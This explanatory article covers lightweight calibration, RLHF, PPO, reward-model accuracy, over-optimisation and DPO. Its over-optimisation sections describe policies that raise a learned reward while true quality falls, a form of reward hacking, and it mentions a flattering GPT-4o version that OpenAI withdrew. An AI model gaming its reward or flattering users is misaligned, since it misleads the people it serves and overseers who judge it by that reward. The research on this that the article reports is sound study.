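# Lightweight calibration methods for tuning model behaviour from preference signals

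## Preference signals, reward models and decision spaces

Lightweight calibration methods change how an AI model behaves by fitting a few numbers to evidence of what people want, leaving most or all of the model unchanged. The numbers might be how confident a shopping assistant must be before it buys something, or how much weight brevity gets relative to detail when software picks among drafts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the heavier and better-known alternative, fits one model to people's comparisons of outputs and then trains another model to score highly according to the first.

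The *policy* is the model being tuned, viewed as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. If a user asks a chatbot for a restaurant, its policy might put 40% on one place, 25% on another and the rest on everything else it could write. Tuning changes these probabilities. A *preference signal* is any evidence of what a person wants from the policy. A *reward model* gives an output a single numerical score, meant to predict which outputs people prefer. It can be a neural network with billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or a weighted sum of just three features.

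Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a formula for turning pairwise choices into scores in 1952, with taste tests in mind. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) credits Ernst Zermelo with the same idea for chess in 1929. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used the formula to train neural networks to play Atari games and move simulated robots, based on people's choices between short video clips. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the approach to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. People preferred the smallest InstructGPT model's answers to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

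### What each kind of signal reveals

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every signal as a choice from a set of options, which the person may see or which may only be implied by the situation. What the signal reveals about the person's preferences depends on the options they passed up.

A comparison has the simplest option set, since the rater picks one of two outputs. It records which output is preferred but not by how much, so "slightly better" and "vastly better" produce the same data point. Comparisons are also quick. Contractors working for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds to answer a typical query about two clips, and in some domains people found comparing easier than giving a score.

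*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) models a rating as a choice of a number from a scale, with the output held fixed. Ratings can show how strongly someone prefers one output to another, since a 7 and a 2 are further apart than a 5 and a 4. But the person has to keep a scale in mind, and it is not obvious what a 5 would mean for a poem in the manner of Shakespeare. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected ratings and comparisons on the same pairs of chatbot answers and turned the ratings into orderings. On 500 pairs that people judged, the two agreed only 41% of the time. Most of the mismatch came from ties, where people gave two answers the same rating but picked a winner side by side, or rated them differently but called them equal side by side. Where both formats produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time. Bansal and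 colleagues trace part of this disagreement to people weighing different qualities when they rate than when they compare.

Approval feedback, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, requires only one output. The methods that *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) reviews score that output against a reference point, treating approval as a sign that it is better than the reference and disapproval as a sign that it is worse. Jeon and colleagues similarly interpret reward and punishment as a comparison between what the machine did and what the person expected it to do. But nobody observes that expectation, and a thumbs-up from someone who expected little is weak evidence. Approval also doesn't show which of two outputs is better if both received a thumbs-up.

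A correction shows the direction in which a model's output should change. Someone who cuts a reply from four paragraphs to one shows that they prefer the shorter version and roughly what was wrong with the longer one. In robotics, where this work started, a person corrects the robot by pushing its arm, and the implied options are all the other pushes they could have made at that moment. A more cautious interpretation considers only the original and the corrected version, and treats the correction as one more comparison.

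Switching models is another preference signal. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, GPT-5 launched with a router, which chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. OpenAI trained the router partly on the occasions when users switched models themselves. The implied options are to stay or to leave, so a switch resembles the off button in the scheme of Jeon and colleagues, where pressing the button shows that the person preferred stopping to whatever was about to happen. Switches are easy to collect and come from real use, but they are vague because they don't show whether the user found the answer wrong or slow. In December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to its reasoning model for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*.

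*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, a full set of comparisons leaves less ambiguity about the weights than a full set of either corrections or demonstrations (in which the person performs the task). This is because a comparison can set any two behaviours against each other, while corrections and demonstrations only rank behaviours that share a starting point.

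This advantage is limited. In a small navigation example from Jeon and colleagues, a single demonstration rules out more candidate rewards than a single comparison, because it shows that the chosen route is preferred to every alternative rather than to just one. People who compare chatbot answers also usually see two replies to the same prompt, which is like comparing two routes from the same starting point, so most of the proved advantage presumably disappears in that setting.

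### The Bradley-Terry model

Some rule has to connect choices to scores. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the chance of preferring output A to output B is the logistic function of the difference in their scores, where the logistic function, written σ, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.0. The difference is 1.0, so the model predicts that 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73%, of people will pick A. Scores of 5.0 and 4.0 give the same 73%, since only the difference enters the formula. A gap of 2.0 gives 88%, a gap of 3.0 gives 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, and a gap of 1.0 here corresponds to about 174 Elo points. The comparisons don't determine the zero point, so Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting the scores until answers written by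 their own labellers averaged zero.

Fitting runs the formula backwards. For each comparison, with w the output the person preferred and l the one they rejected, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(w) − r(l))

and the fit adjusts the scores until the average loss is as small as possible. In the example, a person who picks A adds 0.31 to the total and a person who picks B adds 1.31. If 73 in 100 really do pick A, a gap of 1.0 is where the average bottoms out. A gap of 3.0 would fit the 73 better, but the 27 who disagreed would then cost about 3.05 each. Put a fixed reference point in place of the rejected output's score and the same expression becomes the loss for a thumbs-up.

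Bradley works through a taste test of four versions of one product, with 372 comparisons. His notation gives each version a "worth", and the score above is its logarithm. The second version is far ahead with a worth of 0.52, followed by the third with 0.23, the fourth with 0.14 and the first with 0.11. The tasters never compared the third version with the fourth, but the model can still predict that the third would win 62% of the time, because both were compared with the other two. Most of the model's appeal is that it needs only three free parameters to make predictions for all six pairs, including the untested one.

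The Bradley-Terry model rests on fairly strong assumptions. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) list them in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*: each output has one fixed true score, each judge adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution. The logistic assumption hardly matters. If the biases are normally distributed instead, the result is the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model, which Bradley reports gives very similar answers in practice.

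People may not share one true score for each option. In an example from the 1952 paper, two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three diets. The first judge chose the first diet in one of ten comparisons, and the second chose it in seven of ten. When their results are pooled, the diets win 8, 12 and 10 times out of 20, which looks like indifference even though the judges' tastes differed sharply.

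How exact the scores must be depends on how they are used. Sun and colleagues point out that picking the best output only requires ranking the outputs correctly, so any loss that recovers the right order will do, and Bradley-Terry is one choice among several. A rule that acts only above a certain score requires more than the right order, because someone has to set the threshold on that particular scale.

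### Decision spaces

The decision space is the set of options the policy chooses from. It varies more than anything else in this subject, as three tasks show.

An assistant that notices its user is low on printer ink can either buy a cartridge or ask first. If a fixed model already estimates how likely the user is to want the purchase, the only number left to fit is the threshold above which the assistant buys. Each "you should have asked" or "just buy it next time" is evidence about where to set that threshold. A *gate* is a rule like this one, outside the main model, that decides whether the model acts, asks, refuses or stays silent.

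When an assistant chooses which of five models should answer a question, there are ten possible pairs to compare and four score differences to estimate. A company with many users can collect thousands of comparisons for each pair, so estimation is easy as long as one ranking applies to all questions. If the best model for code is not the best for poetry, ten kinds of question require forty differences, and the same feedback has to cover all of them.

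The third task is to write any reply of 500 words. With just ten sensible words at each position, there are 10^500 possible replies. Two people will never judge the same pair unless somebody arranges it, and nearly every reply the policy writes will be new. A table of scores is therefore useless, and the score has to be a function of the text so that judgments about some replies carry over to others. The simple version, which Sun and colleagues trace to work by Springall in 1973, makes the score a weighted sum of measured features, and fitting it is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two replies' features. RLHF uses a large neural network instead. Ouyang and colleagues treat the entire reply to a prompt as one choice with a single score.

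Large spaces also make some signals awkward to use. Taken literally, a demonstration is a choice from all possible behaviours. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, note that this becomes hard to optimise when the space is very large and the reward is not a simple weighted sum. They instead rank only observed behaviours.

A designer can shrink the decision space with a method known as best-of-n. Bansal and colleagues had a fixed model write 64 answers to each question and used a reward model to choose one, so the choice was among 64 options rather than all possible texts. This makes the reward model's task easier, but less than the small number of options suggests, because the answers are new each time and the model still has to score text that nobody has judged.

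### Four senses of "lightweight"

A method can be light in the number of options, the number of fitted parameters, the amount of feedback or the amount of computation, and a method that is light in one of these may not be light in the others. For example, *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports raising a language model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91% by training 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes in total. Finding their values still required reinforcement learning on the whole training set.

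| Case | Options | Fitted numbers | Feedback | Computing work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste test in Bradley | 4 products | 3 | 372 comparisons | about 10 rounds of arithmetic |
| Public chatbot ranking in Sun and colleagues | 130 models | 129 | 1.7 million comparisons | one statistical fit |
| New game and robot behaviours in Christiano and colleagues | every possible behaviour | two sets of deep networks | about an hour of human time | full reinforcement learning |
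| Best-of-64 in Bansal and colleagues | 64 sampled answers | none in the policy, a small add-on in the reward model | 46,500 comparisons, made by another AI model | 64 answers written for each one used |
| 13-parameter training in Morris and colleagues | every possible solution | 13 | automatic marking of 7,500 problems | about 90,000 sampled solutions |

The chatbot ranking has few options and a lot of feedback, with more than 26,000 matches per model on average. Reward models for text usually have to score many outputs with little feedback on each. Sun and colleagues describe the typical dataset as one in which each output appears in only one comparison. The reward in the 13-parameter result came from checking answers against a key, so the result does not establish that 13 parameters can represent a person's taste in prose.

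Whether a method most needs to save feedback or compute depends on who is tuning the model. One person adjusting their own assistant will probably never make 372 comparisons, so the method has to work with little feedback. A company with millions of users has plenty of feedback and worries more about the cost of each answer. Best-of-64 is a poor fit there because it generates 64 candidates for every answer, even though it leaves the policy unchanged.

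### Two meanings of "calibration"

*Parametric calibration* means fitting a few numbers, such as the ink-buying threshold, that map a fixed model's scores or features to behaviour. The word "calibration" is borrowed from instruments, where someone adjusts the dial without changing the mechanism.

*Calibrated probabilities* are forecasts that match observed frequencies. When a model gives events a 70% chance, they should happen about 70% of the time. Bradley checks the taste test in this way. The fitted worths imply that the second version should beat the first in about 116 of their 140 comparisons, and it won 112. They also imply that the second version should beat the third in about 44 of 63, and it won 46.

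Calibrated probabilities and preferred behaviour can each occur without the other. Suppose the shopping assistant reports 90% confidence on purchases that users turn out to want only 70% of the time. Its probabilities are badly calibrated, yet a threshold of 95% might still produce exactly the behaviour its user likes. Conversely, a calibrated probability of 70% is not enough to decide whether to buy. The decision also depends on how much the user minds an unwanted cartridge compared with an interruption, which only a preference signal can show.

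## What full reinforcement learning from human feedback requires

RLHF changes every parameter of the policy, often billions of them, whereas setting the ink-buying threshold changes one number. RLHF requires written examples, ranked outputs, a reward model, and a training run that holds up to four large models in memory at once. Most later systems use a modified version of the procedure that Ouyang and colleagues followed for InstructGPT.

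### From written examples to a trained policy

A pretrained language model continues text, so it may follow a request for a story with more requests for stories. The first step is therefore supervised fine-tuning, in which labellers write good replies to sample prompts and the developers train the model to imitate them. Ouyang and colleagues trained their model on the examples 16 times. It began to overfit after the first pass, meaning that its predictions on unseen examples got worse, but the extra passes still improved people's ratings of its replies.

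In the second step, this starting policy generates several replies to each new prompt, and a labeller ranks them. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine replies at a time. Ranking nine replies produces 36 pairwise comparisons, instead of the one produced by choosing between two replies.

The third step builds the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues took a supervised fine-tuned model, replaced the layer that produces word probabilities with one that outputs a single number, and trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss. When they shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data, because the 36 pairs from one ranking are far from independent: each reply appears in eight of them. Feeding in each ranking as one unit solved this. It also saved computation, because the model had to process each reply only once.

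The fourth step is reinforcement learning, which needs no further human labelling. The policy generates replies to unlabelled prompts, the reward model scores the replies, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely.

### The objective

With π for the policy being trained and π₀ for the frozen starting policy, the training run tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

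average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + c × average of log π(pretraining text)

The first average is over prompts x and the replies y that the current policy generates. The term r(x, y) is the reward model's score.

The second term penalizes drift from the starting policy. If the policy is now ten times as likely to write some reply as the starting policy was, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β set to 0.1 the penalty lowers the reply's reward by 0.23. The average of this log ratio over the policy's own replies is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is measured in nats and is zero when the two policies are identical. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on replies much like the starting policy's, and its scores are less reliable on text that differs from them.

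The last term rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary pretraining text. Without it, InstructGPT got worse at several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing in pretraining text reversed most of these losses. Ouyang and colleagues also tried strengthening the KL penalty by raising β, but this lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on two reading tests.

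Without the pretraining term, the best possible policy multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reward model's score for that reply, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. When β is small, the reward model's scores can therefore outweigh the starting policy's probabilities.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a prompt has three possible replies. The starting policy writes them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time, and their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model bases 60% of its score on true acceptability and 40% on an irrelevant feature. If only the third reply has that feature, at full strength, the learned rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst reply scores highest.

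| Policy | Chance of each reply | Average learned reward | Average true acceptability | KL from start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 49%, 49%, 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Best policy at β = 0.1 | 78%, 13%, 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.3 |
| Best policy at β = 0.02 | 14%, 0%, 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 | 3.1 |

At the moderate setting, the model mainly shifts from the second-best reply to the best one, and true quality rises. At the weak setting, it mostly gives the flawed reply. The learned reward rises in both runs and is higher at the weak setting, so anyone watching only that number would wrongly think the weak setting was better.

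### Proximal policy optimisation

Nobody can apply that formula to every possible text, so training must approach the optimum using samples. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes many small changes. *OPPO* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical run as hundreds of steps, each with three stages: the policy writes replies to a batch of prompts, other models score them, and the algorithm updates the parameters.

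One difficulty is credit. The reward model gives one score to a whole reply, but the policy produced the reply one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and some tokens helped more than others. PPO uses another model, the critic, to predict the final reward from an unfinished reply. The surprise at token t is

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

where V is the critic's prediction before and after the token, r(t) is any reward or penalty that arrives at that point, and γ is a discount on later rewards, often close to 1. If the critic predicted 0.4 before a token and 0.7 after it, and γ is 1, the surprise is +0.3 and the token looks like a good choice. The *advantage* of a token, written Â, adds its own surprise to those of the tokens after it, with weights that shrink with distance.

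PPO then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the others, within limits. Let ρ be the token's new probability divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the sample. The algorithm maximises the average of

min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) Â )

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. With ε at 0.2, a good token that had a 10% chance earns nothing more once its chance passes 12%, and a bad one earns nothing more below 8%. A few lucky samples therefore can't drag the policy very far in one step. This limit applies to each step, while the KL penalty applies to the total distance from the starting policy. A run needs both, since hundreds of small steps can add up to a long way.

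### How much preference data people collect

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on three datasets that are small by present standards: about 13,000 prompts with written replies for the supervised step, 33,000 prompts with rankings for the reward model, and 31,000 unlabelled prompts for the reinforcement learning. Each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs, so the reward model's dataset contained between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. About 40 contractors did the work, and to limit costs, most comparisons were judged by only one contractor each.

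Annotators put more effort into each pair in recent human-labelled datasets. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 40,476 comparisons from over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-point scale, ranging from the first response being "much better" to the second being "much better", and justified their choice in a sentence or two. Those who judged code needed software engineering experience, and those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree. Annotators could search the web but not use language models.

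Three judgments on each of the 40,476 items in this set would take about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work for one person. An average item has about 6,000 characters of conversation and replies, roughly 1,000 words, which takes four minutes to read at an ordinary pace. The estimate allows one more minute to decide and write the justification. Specialists also cost more per hour than general contractors.

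The other approach is to let software do most of the labelling. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million after curation. For the first million or so, people checked a core set of pairs, and language models labelled similar pairs using the human-checked ones as examples. The remaining tens of millions went through automatic filters. These kept a pair if trained reward models agreed with its label, and sent many of the doubtful pairs to language models.

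Tests by Liu and colleagues suggest that human curation accounted for much of the improvement. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the reward model they started from, while about 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat the best earlier open reward model, which was almost nine times as large. In a smaller test, curation by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 points with human curation. Annotators added 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two replies, but 3.2 points when they also had guidelines for each item, search engines and other tools.

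The choice of pairs affects how informative each label is. A common method is to have a model write N replies, then pair the best one with either the worst or a random one from the rest. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show that a larger N makes each comparison clearer but leaves out comparisons between middling replies. They recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when generating replies is the main expense.

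### How accurate reward models are

Reward models range widely in size. InstructGPT used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for its 175-billion-parameter policy, because training a larger one was unstable and took a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues trained reward models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues built theirs on a 70-billion-parameter model.

InstructGPT-style reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers whose data they had trained on and 69.6% of choices by new labellers. Random guessing would get 50%. Eight earlier open reward models, including two with 70 billion parameters, scored between 59% and 64% on a test of real human preferences that Liu and colleagues used. Liu and colleagues' own models scored between 65% and 80%. Developers often quote much higher figures from RewardBench, an older test set with more clear-cut labels.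 One of the 70-billion-parameter models scored 95% on RewardBench and 64% on the human preference test.

Disagreement between labellers limits how high these figures can go. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed on about 73% of pairs. If the split were the same on every pair, it would have to be about 84 to 16, and a model that always predicted the majority choice would match a randomly chosen labeller 84% of the time. If labellers were instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest, that model would match only 73% of the time. The reward model's 72.4% was therefore somewhere between less than one point and about twelve points below the best possible accuracy, and the agreement rate alone can't narrow that range.

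Wang and colleagues report much higher agreement, 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. However, they calculated it after keeping only the three most similar judgments of each pair and discarding pairs on which even those differed widely. This filtering produces cleaner training data, but it makes the figure a poor guide to how often people in general would agree, and it probably removed some real differences in taste.

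The reward model's accuracy is measured on replies from particular models, but reinforcement learning then changes the policy. A reward model that was right 72% of the time about the starting policy's replies may do much worse on the replies the policy writes 300 steps later. Ouyang and colleagues point out that developers can repeat the cycle: they collect comparisons on the current policy's outputs, train a new reward model on them and continue training the policy. Each repeat needs more human labels.

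### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means raising the learned reward so far that the quality it is meant to measure falls, as in the last row of the three-reply example. To measure this with people, researchers would need fresh human judgments at many points in many training runs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a model in place of the human judges.

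Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" model, in place of human judgment, to label 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and optimised a policy against each proxy. Because the gold model could score any reply without human labellers, they could plot true quality throughout optimisation. They used both PPO, with the KL penalty mostly switched off, and best-of-n.

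In both cases the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b for constants that depend on the reward model, these curves fit the gold score:

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the policy is no better than the starting policy. The second peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and would return to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance, if the formula holds that far. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, then found that it also predicted the gold score at n = 60,000. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a fit to known data alone.

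Larger reward models and more data both raised the peak gold score, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, and repeating the same data four times did not help. A policy five times as large started from a better score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In these experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that other settings might give a different result.

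Gao and colleagues think quality falls instead of levelling off because the policy starts producing answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may score length itself, and the policy can then write answers far longer than any that people compared. Gao and colleagues had seen such overlong answers in other experiments with InstructGPT. Noise in the reward model can't explain the fall, because if the learned reward were true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, half of each gain in reward would be real and quality would still rise.

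This is also the best argument for refreshing the reward model. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is b·d·log k higher than with a single round, so four rounds would gain about 1.4·b·d. The benefit grows slowly with the number of rounds, and refreshing does not reduce ordinary noise, which enters the formula through a.

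Later studies found the same pattern in other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the curve Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning to methods such as direct preference optimisation, which train on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the decline can begin before the first pass through the data is complete.

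Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of data, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the attainable gain grows roughly like √min(log M, K). The log M term arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M replies and give no information about the rest, and the best of 2M random draws from a bell curve improves only with the square root of log M.

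They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold score, and about 95% when they added enough noise to flip a third of the labels. It fitted clearly better than formulas in which the gain is proportional to M or √M. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well, so the evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence that the gain grows very slowly.

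In practice, collecting more data helps only a little. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by just 25%. The same increase justifies about 4.6 more nats of drift from the starting policy, and drift beyond that risks over-optimisation.

Neither experiment used human judges, so the exact curves may well differ with people. Aouad and colleagues also chose among or reweighted fixed samples without training a policy. Human labellers sometimes choose a reply that only looks right, an error that a gold model can't reproduce. The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is a likely example. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists several partial remedies, including combining several reward models and collecting new preferences as the policy changes. According to *Reinforcement Learning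 from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, establishing the conditions under which optimising a learned reward is safe is among the field's most important open problems.

### Memory and machines

PPO uses four models: the policy, the critic, the reward model and a frozen copy of the starting policy for the KL penalty. If each has 7 billion parameters, a frozen model needs about 14 GB of memory, at 2 bytes per parameter, and a trained one needs about 112 GB, at 16 bytes per parameter. Those 16 bytes consist of 2 for the working copy, 2 for the gradient (the direction in which to change the parameter), 4 for a more precise master copy, and 8 for two running averages that the usual optimiser keeps.

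| Model | Bytes per parameter | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Policy (trained) | 16 | 112 GB |
| Critic (trained) | 16 | 112 GB |
| Starting policy (frozen) | 2 | 14 GB |
| Reward model (frozen) | 2 | 14 GB |
| Total | | 252 GB |

Just running the 7-billion-parameter policy takes 14 GB of memory, so training it this way needs 18 times as much. The total excludes activations, the intermediate results stored during training, which grow with the length of the replies. Yan and colleagues ran one experiment with a policy of this size on eight H200 GPUs, which have 141 GB each.

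Dropping the critic saves the most memory. *AsyncFlow* (2025) explains that GRPO, a newer algorithm, replaces the critic by having the policy generate a group of replies to each prompt and comparing each reply with the others in its group. This cuts the total in the example to 140 GB, but the policy has to generate more replies, and generating them is the slow part of training.

*ReFlow* (2026) reports that generating replies can take around 80% of training time. *Part II* (2025), which describes a system called ROLL Flash, puts the share at over 70%, mainly for training on tasks with checkable answers, where replies tend to be long. Ordinary chat training may spend a smaller share of its time generating replies.

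Generation is slow because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the GPU must read all 14 GB of the policy's parameters from memory, and it does little arithmetic with them, although one read can serve every reply in a batch. Yan and colleagues measured GPU use below 40% during generation. Scoring and training work on finished replies, so they can process all the tokens at once. Uneven reply lengths make generation even less efficient, because 111 replies in a batch of 112 may be finished while the GPU is still generating the last one. According to *Part II*, adding GPUs does little to solve this problem.

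*Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) describes mainstream systems as running the stages one after another on a shared pool of GPUs. Yan and colleagues overlap the stages. Their reward model starts processing each reply while the policy is still generating it. They also add a few extra prompts to each batch, so training can proceed with the replies that finish first and leave the rest for the next step. One training run of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs took 2,300 minutes instead of 4,300, or about 310 GPU-hours instead of 570, with the same final reward. Across four tests, training was 1.8 to 2.8 times as fast.

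Other systems run generation and training continuously on separate GPUs. This requires another copy of the policy for generation, according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), which adds up to 14 GB in the example. The policy also learns from replies that a slightly older version of it wrote. *LlamaRL* (2025) reports that the effect is negligible with suitable corrections, while Yan and colleagues found slower learning and a worse final model when the replies were five steps old. Both may be right, since the damage presumably depends on the lag and the corrections. In October 2026, *ReFlow* still found idle GPU time in such systems, partly because the balance between generation and training shifts during a run.

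### What the expense buys

Full reinforcement learning from human feedback takes little computation compared with pretraining. Training the largest InstructGPT model with PPO took 60 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day), less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. But that is still far too much for someone who only wants their shopping assistant to ask before it buys ink.

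Full reinforcement learning from human feedback changes how a model behaves on almost any prompt, including kinds that no labeller judged. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's replies to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

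The training data was over 96% English, yet the change carried over to other languages. When asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story. A gate could have blocked GPT-3's reply but not written a better one. Best-of-64 would have worked if one of the 64 drafts had been a story. If the desired behaviour appears once in a million drafts, picking the best draft requires about a million drafts per answer. Reinforcement learning can reach that behaviour gradually if replies closer to it score higher, because each step samples from a policy that earlier steps have changed.

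GPT-3 already had some of this behaviour. Ouyang and colleagues note that it could answer questions about code and work in other languages, but needed more careful prompting. On one code question in their examples, it was right about half the time. Much of the improvement from RLHF was that the model did these things reliably without the user having to know the right prompt.

Mistakes in the preference signal spread just as widely. InstructGPT's labellers had instructions to reward humility about uncertain facts, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why the model hedged so much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately.

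## Training directly on preferences without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without first fitting a reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization*, which treats the policy's own probabilities as the reward model.

### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the best possible policy under the KL-penalised objective of RLHF:

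π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the normaliser, the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it for text, because it is a sum over every reply the model could write.

Rafailov and colleagues take logarithms and solve for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Anyone who had the best policy could therefore work out the rewards, apart from a constant that is the same for every reply to a given prompt. In the earlier example with three replies, the best policy at β = 0.1 changes their probabilities from 49%, 49% and 2% to 78%, 13% and 9%. The first term of the formula is then 0.05, −0.13 and 0.15. Adding the constant, 0.49, gives the learned rewards of 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

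The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both replies to a prompt have the same constant, so the normaliser cancels. With the policy being trained, π, in place of the unknown best policy, the usual loss for a preferred reply w and a rejected reply l becomes

loss = −log σ( β log( π(w|x) / π₀(w|x) ) − β log( π(l|x) / π₀(l|x) ) )

This is the loss for training a reward model, except that β log(π/π₀), the *implicit reward*, replaces the score. Calculating it requires only the summed log-probabilities of each reply's tokens under the policy and under a frozen copy of the starting policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model matches some policy's implicit reward, up to a constant for each prompt, so the substitution loses no generality.

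### One step on one pair

Suppose a labeller prefers the first of the three replies to the second. Before training, the policy is identical to the starting policy, so both implicit rewards are zero. The predicted probability of the labeller's choice is therefore 50%, and the loss is 0.693.

A gradient step raises the log-probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one. Both changes have the weight

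β × σ( implicit reward of l − implicit reward of w )

which here is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the policy consist of three adjustable numbers, one per reply, whose exponentials are proportional to the probabilities. With a step size of 2, the first number rises by 0.1 and the second falls by 0.1. The probabilities move from 49%, 49% and 2% to 54%, 44% and 2%, and the loss falls to 0.683.

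The weight shrinks as the policy learns the pair. When the preferred reply's implicit reward is 3 higher than the other's, the weight is about a tenth of its starting value. When it is 3 lower, the weight is almost twice its starting value. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

Some prompts produce hardly any gradient. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Are you an AI assistant?", to which nearly all replies are about equally good. A question about how to hack a computer gets both refusals and instructions, so its pairs of replies are more informative. UltraFeedback is a dataset of about 61,000 comparisons labelled by a language model. Training on the 10% of its prompts with the most varied preferences produced a better model than training on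 all of them, but estimating that variation required a reward model.

### What DPO removes and what it keeps

DPO needs no separate reward model or critic, and it doesn't generate replies during training. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, it keeps one trained model and one frozen model in 126 GB of memory, compared with 252 GB for PPO. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) estimates that training with PPO takes four to eight times the resources of simpler methods.

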